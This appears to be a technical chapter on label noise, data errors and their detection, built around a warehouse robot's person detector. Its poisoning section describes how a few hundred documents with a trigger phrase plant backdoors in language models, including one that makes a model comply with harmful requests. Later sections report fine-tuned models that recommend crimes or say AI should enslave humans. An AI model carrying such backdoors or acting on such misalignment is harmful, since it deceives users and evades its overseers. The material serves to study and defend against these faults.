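The effect of label noise on two classes can be worked out exactly. Let $p$ be the true probability that a given image shows a person within three metres. It is close to 0 or 1 for most images and somewhere in between for a dark shape behind a pallet. Annotators overlook a share $a$ of the people, and they report a person in a share $b$ of the images without one. The probability that the image has the label 1 is then

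$$q = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = (1-a-b)\,p + b$$

Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, use this formula to separate noise that biases a classifier from noise that mostly does not. With the usual loss function and enough data, the network's output approaches $q$, because it sees only the labels. The robot stops when the output exceeds 0.5. As long as $a+b$ is less than 1, this is the same as stopping when

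$$p > \frac{0.5-b}{1-a-b}$$

If annotators make both mistakes equally often, with $a=b=0.2$, the right-hand side is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. A fifth of the labels are wrong, but the robot still stops exactly when it should. If they overlook 30 percent of the people and never label one who isn't there ($a=0.3$, $b=0$), the threshold rises to $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71. The robot then drives on even when the probability that someone is in front of it is 0.6 or 0.7. If the rates are swapped ($a=0$, $b=0.3$), the threshold falls to about 0.29 and the robot stops needlessly.

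In the dangerous case, the robot still detects people in plain view, because the output is 0.7 when $p=1$. It misses people who are hard to make out because they are half hidden or badly lit. But if annotators overlook more than half of the people, the output is below 0.5 even when $p=1$, and the robot never stops for anyone.

Because $q$ rises whenever $p$ does, the noise doesn't change the order in which the network ranks images. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the theory to gamma-ray astronomy, concludes that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) gives that threshold as $(1+b-a)/2$ and estimates both rates from the noisy data. For the robot with $a=0.3$, the threshold is 0.35, so an engineer could repair the fault by changing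 one number in the code. But the engineer would need to know $a$ and $b$, which Poyiadzi and colleagues point out are hard to estimate in practice.

Balanced noise also increases the number of examples needed, which the formula doesn't show because it assumes unlimited data. With $a=b=0.2$, a difference of 0.1 in $p$ becomes a difference of 0.06 in the labels. The number of examples needed to measure a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so near the cut the team needs about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many images to be equally sure as it would with correct labels.

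### A low error rate and a missed group

The derivation assumes that error rates are the same for all people. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers the more general case, in which error rates vary with the input. An average can be badly misleading in that case.

Suppose 4,000 of the robot's 200,000 images show a person near, and 40 of those people use a wheelchair. Annotators follow an instruction to mark anyone "standing or walking", so they label all 40 images 0. For wheelchair users, $a$ is then 1 and $b$ is 0, so $q$ is 0 however clearly the image shows them, and a network that fits its labels perfectly misses every one of them. This fault is hard to see in the overall figures, because only 0.02 percent of the labels are wrong and the average rate of overlooked people is $40/4{,}000$, or 1 percent, for which the formula gives a cut of 0.505.

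An overall test score will hardly reveal this fault. A test set of 20,000 similar images contains about four wheelchair users. If annotators labelled it under the same instruction, the network's answers on all four count as correct. Even if somebody corrected the test labels, the network would still be right on 99.98 percent of the images. In practice it might, by luck, detect some wheelchair users because they resemble seated workers whose labels are correct.

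The technical report also uses the example of a person in a wheelchair, but to show how hard it is to define every case covered by a goal such as detecting all pedestrians on the road. Both problems can occur in one project. If the robot's requirement covers "any part of a person", the labelling instruction contradicts it, and someone can find the mistake by comparing the two. If the requirement itself uses the word "pedestrian", the annotators, the instruction and the data may all conform to it.

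Adding several hundred correctly labelled images of wheelchair users would probably fix the fault. But according to the technical report, engineers cannot test their effect separately, because the new images also affect how the network handles every other risk. In ordinary software, a new check for one hazard can usually be kept separate from the checks for the others.

### Training on wrong labels

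In experiments, random noise lowers accuracy more than the two-class formula suggests. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026), a small network learned to sort the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. After ten passes through the data, its average accuracy over five runs at each noise level was 59.4 percent without added noise, 52.6 percent with 25 percent noise and 44.8 percent with 50 percent noise. Longer training narrowed the gap at 25 percent noise from about seven points to about five.

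A network can learn from mostly wrong labels only because the errors are spread across classes. If 60 percent of the labels are wrong at random among ten classes, each wrong class gets less than 7 percent of the labels and the right one still gets 40. With two classes, the same error rate would teach the network the opposite of the truth. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measured the damage by repairing labels and training again, so the accuracy gained is a minimum estimate of the accuracy lost to the errors. At 60 percent random noise, the repair raised accuracy by 28 to 47 points. On a set of labels from human annotators, about 39 percent of them wrong, it raised accuracy by 11.6 points with one type of network and 17 with another.

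Language models seemed for a while to be an exception. Developers train many of them to reason by giving them problems with stored answers, which serve as labels. The model writes several solutions, a program compares each result with the stored answer, and training makes the matching solutions more likely. Several groups reported that this worked almost as well when the stored answers were wrong. In one of these experiments, a model trained only on wrong answers performed within 5 percent of a model trained on right ones.

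Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the data behind that result. Of 20 answers marked as incorrect, 8 were correct. Some had been marked wrong because the data set listed only one of several valid answers, and others because their format differed. Zhu and Kang used language models and manual checks to remove 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers, which left 12,769 problems. Training on these gave results 8.5 to 10 percent below training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. The shortfall grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 percent when one in ten was wrong to 9.8 percent when all were. With half the answers wrong, five published techniques, some designed to correct for noise, did about as well as the basic method.

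Zhu and Kang also tested real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a collection that pairs English questions with database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This result is more useful to an engineer because human annotators seldom make errors at random.

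*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why some wrong answers in training data do more harm than others. If the model sometimes produces the stored wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake. If it never does, no solution earns a reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Even wrong answers that the model never produces reduce the gains from training. A model with four billion parameters averaged 24.8 on six mathematics tests before training. After training on 800 problems, it averaged 44.5 when a tenth of the stored answers were wrong in this way, but only 36.1 when half were.

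This account doesn't fit all of Zhu and Kang's results. When they replaced the stored answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, which a model would rarely produce, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 percent *below* that of the untrained model. The training method may explain part of this. It scores each solution by how far its reward $r$ lies above the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

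$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Zhu and Kang used groups of 16 solutions. If eight match the stored answer, each of those eight scores 1. If only one matches, it scores about 3.9, so training strongly reinforces rare accidental matches.

Correct data can also make up for wrong answers, at least at first. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, the model's most frequent answer became correct almost as often on mislabelled problems as on the others, because what it learned from the clean problems carried over. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind. The team then replaced a stored answer once another answer had become steadily more common, which brought the average at 50 percent noise back up to 44.9. The wrong answers in that test were strings the model was unlikely to write. Correcting labels this way is harder when the model tends to make the same mistake as the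 annotator.

### Poisoned documents

An attacker chooses errors that the rest of the data will not contradict. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how many such errors an attacker needs to create a fault in the model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text, which would be a very large amount for a large model.

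Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added poisoned documents to the training text to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents are 0.00016 percent of the training text.

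The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in smaller experiments with other backdoors. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller data set), made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

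Clean text probably gives so little protection because it never contains the trigger phrase. Even with a million ordinary pages in the training data, only the 250 poisoned ones show the model what to write after that phrase. The 40 mislabelled images of wheelchair users are a similar case. They are few, but the training data contains no correctly labelled images of wheelchair users.

The figure of 250 applies only to these models and these simple backdoors. A backdoor triggered by a yellow square in a camera network might need more or fewer poisoned images. The experiments also do not cover models larger than 13 billion parameters, which are now common. They do undermine the argument that a data set is safe because any poison in it must be a tiny fraction of the whole. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because only the attackers know the trigger, and cryptographers have proved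 that some backdoors can escape every efficient test. The technical report recommends that developers keep records of where data came from and who had access to it.

### Narrow errors with broad effects

Fine-tuning experiments on language models have shown that errors in training data can also cause faults that don't resemble them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security hole without warning of it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also sometimes recommended crimes, praised Nazis or declared that AI should enslave humans when asked harmless questions that had nothing to do with code. It gave such answers to 20 percent of a set of selected questions, compared with none before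 the fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models on secure code for similar tasks, and these didn't show the effect. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code didn't show it either if the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind an answer matters as well as its content. The effect also appeared in models that hadn't been trained as assistants, so it doesn't depend on how a particular company makes its models polite.

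Errors in subjects other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on the wrong advice for any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, and a reviewer is more likely to miss it.

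Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features. One feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, had become stronger in all the misaligned models. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned models made bad answers rarer. Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate characters who would give such advice, and those characters also do other bad things.

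The effect varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning on the flawed data partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that fitted the flawed data equally well and stayed better aligned. This suggests that the cause lies more in the data and the original model than in the details of training.

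Most of these experiments used artificial data in which every example was flawed, and a company would have to be very careless to produce such a dataset by accident. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. A general-purpose language model that plans the robot's routes would be at risk of broad misalignment, but the robot's own network is not, because it outputs a single number and has no unrelated behaviour to spoil.

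### Mixing in correct data

Real data sets contain mostly correct examples, which can suppress the effect if there are enough of them. To find out how many are needed, Wang and colleagues kept the data set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent for subtly wrong health advice and at 75 percent for insecure code. After fine-tuning on insecure code, training on just 120 examples of secure code brought misaligned answers down to almost zero. But in the mixed data sets, the internal feature had already risen noticeably at 5 percent bad data, when the model still passed every question.

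*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the team changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned, some in ways that went well beyond poisonous recipes.

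Dubiński and colleagues found more extreme results for code when they trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. The rate was 25 percent when the instructions asked for answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure examples. With the same instructions, it was 22.3 percent when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. Some models still showed the effect when insecure code made up 5 percent of the mixture.

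Dubiński and colleagues found that models could remain misaligned on prompts that resembled code, even after further training on 10,000 helpful conversations. Wang and colleagues had cured misalignment with 120 examples, but they tested for it with standard questions that lacked such cues. Their most effective remedy was secure code, which, unlike conversations about other subjects, directly contradicts the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues also retested the effect of training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 had seemed unharmed by this training, but it became misaligned when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

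Large models can therefore absorb scattered errors with a moderate drop in performance, such as the 1.5 percent that Zhu and Kang measured when one answer in ten was wrong. Errors that share a recognisable feature, such as fish, a code format or a trigger phrase, do much more harm, because training can lower the loss by linking the bad behaviour to that feature. Correct examples without the feature do little to prevent this. Adding more of them may even make the fault harder to find, because the bad behaviour disappears from standard tests first.

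In one set of experiments, the data contained no visible errors. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10 percent of the new model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times as many as for models trained on numbers from well-behaved sources. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after the team filtered out every wrong answer.

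The transfer worked only when both models had started from the same weights or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a proof that if a network takes a small training step, a copy from before the step that learns to imitate it on any data moves in a similar direction. They reproduced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to language models. Engineers often train a small network to imitate a larger one so that it fits on a device like the robot's computer. The transfer is unlikely there because networks of different sizes can't share starting weights. The risk is greater when a company uses an old version of a network to label images for the next version and starts both from the same weights. The new version could then inherit a fault even if an annotator checked every record and found nothing to correct.

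## Checking training data, and what a clean result shows

Label errors are common even in data sets that researchers have used for years. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular collections of images, text and sound and found that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 10 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. A program picked out suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each one, or a random sample in the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The workers saw only what the program had picked out, so the figures are minimums. The program searched only the test set in seven of the ten collections (for ImageNet, the validation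 set that researchers use in its place). Researchers have also found errors in training labels, including ImageNet's.

### What counts as an error

The error rate in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, varies with the definition of an error. The crowd workers confirmed 2,916 wrong labels, or 5.8 percent. Experts then reviewed 1,934 photographs, including 1,000 that the program had passed, and the estimate rose to about 20 percent. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents a new annotation of the whole set, with a box around each immediately visible object. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the original labels with this annotation and counted 11.1 percent as wrong. An older relabelling gave 15.7 percent. The two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 percent of the photographs.

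Much of the gap between 11 and 20 percent comes from photographs that show objects of two classes. The experts counted a single label on such a photograph as an error, and Guo did not. Without these photographs, the experts' figures come to about 9 percent. A team that reports an error rate for its own data therefore has to say what it counted as an error.

### People missing from driving data

Street scenes are closer to the warehouse robot's images. KITTI is a widely used set of images recorded from a car, in which annotators drew a box around each pedestrian and vehicle. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people search 1,497 of these images for pedestrians. Groups of 11 then answered simple questions about each candidate, such as whether it was a real human. Between 18 and 49 percent of the pedestrians had no box or a badly placed one.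 The 18 percent figure excludes people who appear small in the image, doubtful cases and areas that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care". Annotators were allowed to skip people in those areas, so the boxes missing there reflect a gap in the data set's specification.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covered more classes and three more data sets. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. Experts then went through 500 or 600 images from each set and counted the visible objects missing from the old and new annotations.

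| Data set | Missing from the original annotations | Missing from the new annotations |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure again includes the "don't care" areas. For objects at least 40 pixels high on which at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the missing boxes amount to 2.4 percent of the original number. Even the new annotations lack 4 to 12 percent of the visible objects, so a careful second pass doesn't produce a perfect reference.

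In all four sets, missing objects far outnumbered objects with the wrong class. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a smaller check with a similar result, in which researchers corrected 97 KITTI images by hand, adding 430 boxes and removing 41. Annotators overlook objects much more often than they label ones that aren't there, and this one-sided noise makes a network miss people.

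### Medical labels and answer keys

Software supplies many medical labels because doctors' time is expensive. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can compute medical risk scores from a patient's notes, and its makers used GPT-4 to extract the facts each answer depends on. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues ran a newer model five times on each of the 1,047 test questions without showing it the original answers. They accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27 percent of the original answers are wrong or impossible to compute from the notes.

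Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves, one physician per case. They agreed with the new answer in 74 percent of cases and with the original in 20 percent. The corrections therefore need checking too, though these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the team chose the cases for their disagreement. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), radiologists settled 100 disputed labels in a public set of chest scans. The language model's label was right in 72 cases, the original in 25, and both were acceptable in 3. Replacing all 100 labels automatically would have fixed 72 errors and introduced 25 new ones.

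Error rates in answer keys for language models vary just as widely. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports errors in 221 of 4,308 English answer keys, or 5.1 percent. The rate was 13.4 percent for a set of questions from the web and 0.1 percent for a set of reasoning problems. Many of the web questions had several acceptable answers, or answers that change over time. Other language models did the checking, so the counts are less certain than those from human experts.

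### Confident learning

The program that picked out suspicious labels for the crowd workers used confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed in *Confident Learning*. The method compares each label with the predictions of a network that was not trained on that label.

To get such predictions, the robot's engineers could split their images into four parts, train a network on three and run it on the fourth. They would repeat this until every image had a prediction from a network that did not train on it. A network that had trained on an image might have memorised its label.

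The engineers then compute a threshold for each class. For class $j$, this is the average probability that the networks give to $j$ on the images labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x)$$

An image's likely label is the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches more than one, the engineers take the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, they leave the image out of the count. Here are ten images, four labelled "person" and six labelled "empty":

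| Image | Given label | Predicted probability of a person | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Person | 0.80 | Person |
| B | Person | 0.60 | Person |
| C | Person | 0.35 | None |
| D | Person | 0.05 | Empty |
| E to I | Empty | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | Empty |
| J | Empty | 0.48 | Person |

The threshold for "person" is the average of the first four probabilities, 0.45. The average probability of a person in the other six is 0.10, so the threshold for "empty" is 0.90. Image J shows why each class has its own threshold. Its probability of a person is only 0.48, but that is above the threshold for "person" because the networks give people low probabilities in general. J may well show someone half hidden by a pallet, and a network that stops the robot only above 0.5 would treat it as an empty aisle.

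Counting the images gives a table of given labels against likely ones:

| | Likely person | Likely empty |
|---|---|---|
| Given "person" | 2 | 1 |
| Given "empty" | 1 | 5 |

The first row adds up to three because image C dropped out, so the engineers multiply it by 4/3 to match the four labels given. The off-diagonal cells then add up to $1.33 + 1 = 2.33$, which gives an estimated error rate of 23 percent.

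The last step before human review is to rank the images by margin, the probability of the given label minus that of the best alternative. The margin is −0.90 for D, −0.30 for C and 0.04 for J. By default, the 2019 method sends the images in the off-diagonal cells to the reviewers, D first and then J. The 2021 study took only the *number* of errors from the table and reviewed that many images, choosing those with the lowest margins, which here would be D and C. Only the 2019 method's list includes J, the most important image for safety, in which the annotator may have overlooked a person.

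Reviewers have to make the final decision because many flagged labels are correct. On average across the ten collections, the crowd workers confirmed that 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong.

### Errors that the network has learned

Confident learning misses the wrong labels on the robot's 40 images of wheelchair users, because all 40 are labelled 0, for "empty". Any three parts of the data that the engineers train on contain about 30 of these images. The network learns from them to give such images a low probability of a person, say 0.02, so its predictions for the ten or so held-out images agree with their wrong labels. The same happens whichever part is held out, so all 40 images fall on the diagonal of the table and count as correctly labelled.

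Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds the errors exactly. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the image. This holds if annotators overlook a random 5 percent of people, but not if they overlook everyone in a wheelchair. Near-identical frames cause a similar problem. If a tool copies one wrong label to 300 frames of a recording and the engineers split the frames at random, every network has already been trained on the mistake. Engineers can prevent this by keeping all frames of a recording in the same part.

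Such errors are common. The experts who reviewed ImageNet found that 16 percent of the unflagged labels were wrong, compared with 41 percent of the flagged ones. Since about nine tenths of the labels were unflagged, most of the errors were among them. Guo ran 66 networks, all trained on ImageNet's labels, on the same photographs. All 66 disagreed with the label on 1,892 photographs, and 61 percent of those labels were wrong, so unanimous disagreement is a good sign of a labeling mistake. But by Guo's figures, these photographs contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. For the rest, at least one network predicted the same wrong label, in some cases perhaps by chance.

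Larger, generally better networks may do worse at this task. On 1,428 photographs with corrected labels, the large network NASNet repeated the original mistake in 19.6 percent of cases and the small ResNet-18 in 6.5 percent. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the annotators' systematic errors more closely. However, a network related to ResNet-18 had picked out the suspicious labels, which probably favoured ResNet-18 in the comparison.

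Other automatic methods also miss many errors. In the KITTI pedestrian study, programs that compared the labels with a detector's output missed up to 44 percent of the label errors, and up to 66 percent when the count included pedestrians who appear small in the image. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested a signal on 373 questions, 9 of which experts had judged flawed. The signal flagged 11 questions, including 4 of the 9.

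*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) argues that error rates above 20 percent probably come from a defective instruction rather than careless annotators. A defective instruction produces consistent errors, which a network can learn.

### Repeated annotation

Having more than one person label each image protects against careless mistakes. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, gives an example from a car's camera system. Two independent annotators mark the lane boundaries in each image pixel by pixel, and a third annotates a random 10 percent of the images. For the robot's 200,000 images, this would take 420,000 labels. If each annotator independently overlooks 2 percent of the people, both overlook the same person in only 0.04 percent of cases. The third annotator's labels provide an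 estimate of how many errors the first two missed.

Teams often report how far their annotators agree, but a raw percentage is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose each annotator marks 4,000 of the robot's images as showing a person, and only 2,000 of these are the same images. The annotators agree on half of the people, yet on 98 percent of the images. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, corrects for this:

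$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who each mark a random 2 percent of the images would agree on $0.98^2 + 0.02^2$, or 96.08 percent, of them. With an observed agreement of 0.98, kappa is $(0.98-0.9608)/(1-0.9608)$, or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

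A high kappa shows that the annotators read the instruction the same way, even if the instruction is faulty, such as one that says "standing or walking" and leaves out wheelchair users. Disagreement still helps locate errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished, records labels from two sources. A listener checked 197 clips. The final labels were right in 99.3 percent of cases where the sources agreed and 93.5 percent where they didn't. Three of the listener's verdicts later turned out to be wrong.

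Checkers should not see the existing label. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class for kitchen objects in COCO, the share who chose it was almost 17 percentage points higher than without the proposal. They found no such effect for KITTI. They also concluded that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. In the pedestrian study, the quickest procedure asked 11 people "Is it a pedestrian?" about each box, which took 38 seconds of their combined time, and it introduced several hundred errors. The most careful procedure took about 125 seconds per box.

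### Format, coverage and provenance

A program can check some properties of every record without human judgement. For the robot, it can confirm that each image file opens and has the right size, that pixel values lie between 0 and 255, and that each image has exactly one label, either 0 or 1. It can also look for identical images with different labels and for recordings that appear in both the training and the test set. Even well-known collections fail such tests. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found duplicate images in Caltech-256 and two pairs of classes with the same name in ImageNet. These checks cover the whole data set, so a clean result has no sampling error, but they cannot detect a wrong label in a valid format, such as a 0 on a picture of a person.

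ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning, covers a wider range of properties. Part 2 defines measures for characteristics such as accuracy, completeness, consistency, balance and representativeness. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and Part 4 gives guidance on the process, including labelling. A developer still has to decide which measures matter for the product and what values are good enough.

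Coverage checks compare the data with the conditions in which the product must work. Engineers first list attributes of those conditions and the values each can take. An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards' technical report gives checks that become stricter as the safety requirements rise. At the lowest level, the team needs some data for each attribute linked to a major risk. At the middle level, it generally needs data for every pair of values, and at the highest it may need data for every triple.

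For the robot, the list might have three levels of light, four postures, three kinds of clothing, two degrees of concealment, and a clean or dusty lens. This gives $3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 144$ combinations but only 77 pairs of values. The data could cover every pair and still include nobody lying on the floor at night in dark clothes. A dozen or so well-chosen images could cover nearly all the pairs, so the team needs a minimum number of images for each pair. The annex adds that engineers should estimate how often each case occurs and compare the data with that estimate. If they can't get enough data for a case, they may relax the coverage standard, but they should record this and test the case individually in the complete system.

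This check would reveal a shortage of wheelchair users only if "seated in a wheelchair" were one of the four postures. The tags for posture and light are labels too, and they also contain errors.

Provenance records show where each item came from and what people did to it. The Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends applying configuration management, the controlled recording of versions and changes, to data as well as software. For each image, the robot's team could record the warehouse, camera, date, annotator, instruction version and every later correction. If someone then discovers the words "standing or walking" in the instruction, the team can find every image labelled under that version. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for similar details when software extracts labels from doctors' reports, including the tool's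 version, its rules and how it handles uncertain statements. These records make errors easier to trace and fix, but even complete records don't guarantee that the labels are correct.

### No errors in a random sample

A search for suspicious labels can't show that no errors remain. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a systematic clean-up of several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later that year, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reported that an expert using a different signal had found 16 more invalid GSM8K questions. To estimate how many errors remain, a team has to check a random sample of labels.

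Suppose an expert checks $n$ random labels against the images and the requirement and finds no errors. If a share $p$ of all the labels is wrong, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. With 95 percent confidence, the team can rule out every value of $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. The upper limit is therefore

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

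The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A claim that fewer than 0.1 percent of the labels are wrong needs about 3,000 checks without an error. At 125 seconds each, these checks would take 104 hours. If the expert finds one error, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the same claim needs about 4,700 checks. Correcting that label doesn't restore the original limit, because the unchecked labels are no better than before.

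The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. *VeRA* (2026), which uses programs to generate new versions of mathematics problems, reports no errors in 209 generated items, which gives an upper limit of 1.4 percent. But versions from the same program can share a mistake, and counting each of the 149 problem families once raises the limit to 2.0 percent. The effect could be much larger for the robot. If its 3,000 images come from 200 recordings and a tool copied the labels from frame to frame, they may count as little more than 200 independent checks, which gives a limit of 1.5 percent.

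Even 3,000 independent checks provide little information about a rare group. Only 2 percent of the robot's images show a person nearby, so the sample contains about 60 of them. Finding no errors among those 60 gives an upper limit of about 5 percent on the error rate for such images. The team can therefore claim that fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, even though its annotators may have overlooked one person in twenty. Both can be true because 5 percent of the 4,000 images that show a person is 200 images, or 0.1 percent of the data set.

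On average, the sample would contain 0.6 of the 40 wheelchair users, so the chance that it contains none is about $e^{-0.6}$, or 55 percent. If all the other labels are right, the team is more likely than not to get a clean result even if every wheelchair user is mislabeled. Deliberately poisoned data can be rarer still. In the poisoning experiments, 0.00016 percent of the largest language model's training text was poisoned. If all passages were the same length, about one in 200 random samples of 3,000 passages would include a poisoned one.

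The remedy is to sample each important group separately, but a small sample can still miss a high error rate. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how language models handle misleading context, two annotators checked 150 of 959 items from five groups and confirmed one problem. They found nothing wrong in two of the groups, but they checked only 15 items in each, so the upper limit on each group's error rate is still about 18 percent.

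The robot's team could check all 40 images of wheelchair users if it could find them. Images in which the annotators overlooked a person are labelled 0, so they are scattered among more than 196,000 images of supposedly empty aisles. A separate signal would help narrow the search. For example, if a laser scanner had been running beside the camera, the team could concentrate on images labelled "empty" in which the scanner had registered something within three metres.

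All these limits assume that the expert recognises every error. If the expert notices only a share $s$ of them, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$, so someone who notices half needs 6,000 checks to support the same claim. An expert who follows the "standing or walking" instruction notices none of the errors involving wheelchair users ($s = 0$), and could approve all 200,000 labels without finding any of the 40 mistakes.

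## Bugs in the code that trains, converts and runs a network

Correct labels help only if the code delivers them to the network intact. The warehouse robot's braking depends on programs that load the data, train the network, convert the weights and run the result. Neural-network code with a bug often runs to the end and produces a network that works, but less well than it should, whereas a bug in most other software eventually causes an error message or an obviously wrong result.

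### How a network hides a bug

Training can compensate for some bugs. Suppose the program that loads the robot's training images halves every pixel value by mistake. A neuron that should compute $wx$ computes $w \cdot x/2$, and training can correct for this by doubling the first layer's weights, because $2w \cdot x/2 = wx$. The network may turn out as good as one trained without the bug. But if another programmer writes the robot's image loader correctly, the pixel values on the robot are twice as large as those in training. Reviewers of the robot's code would find nothing wrong, because the bug is in a program that never runs on the robot.

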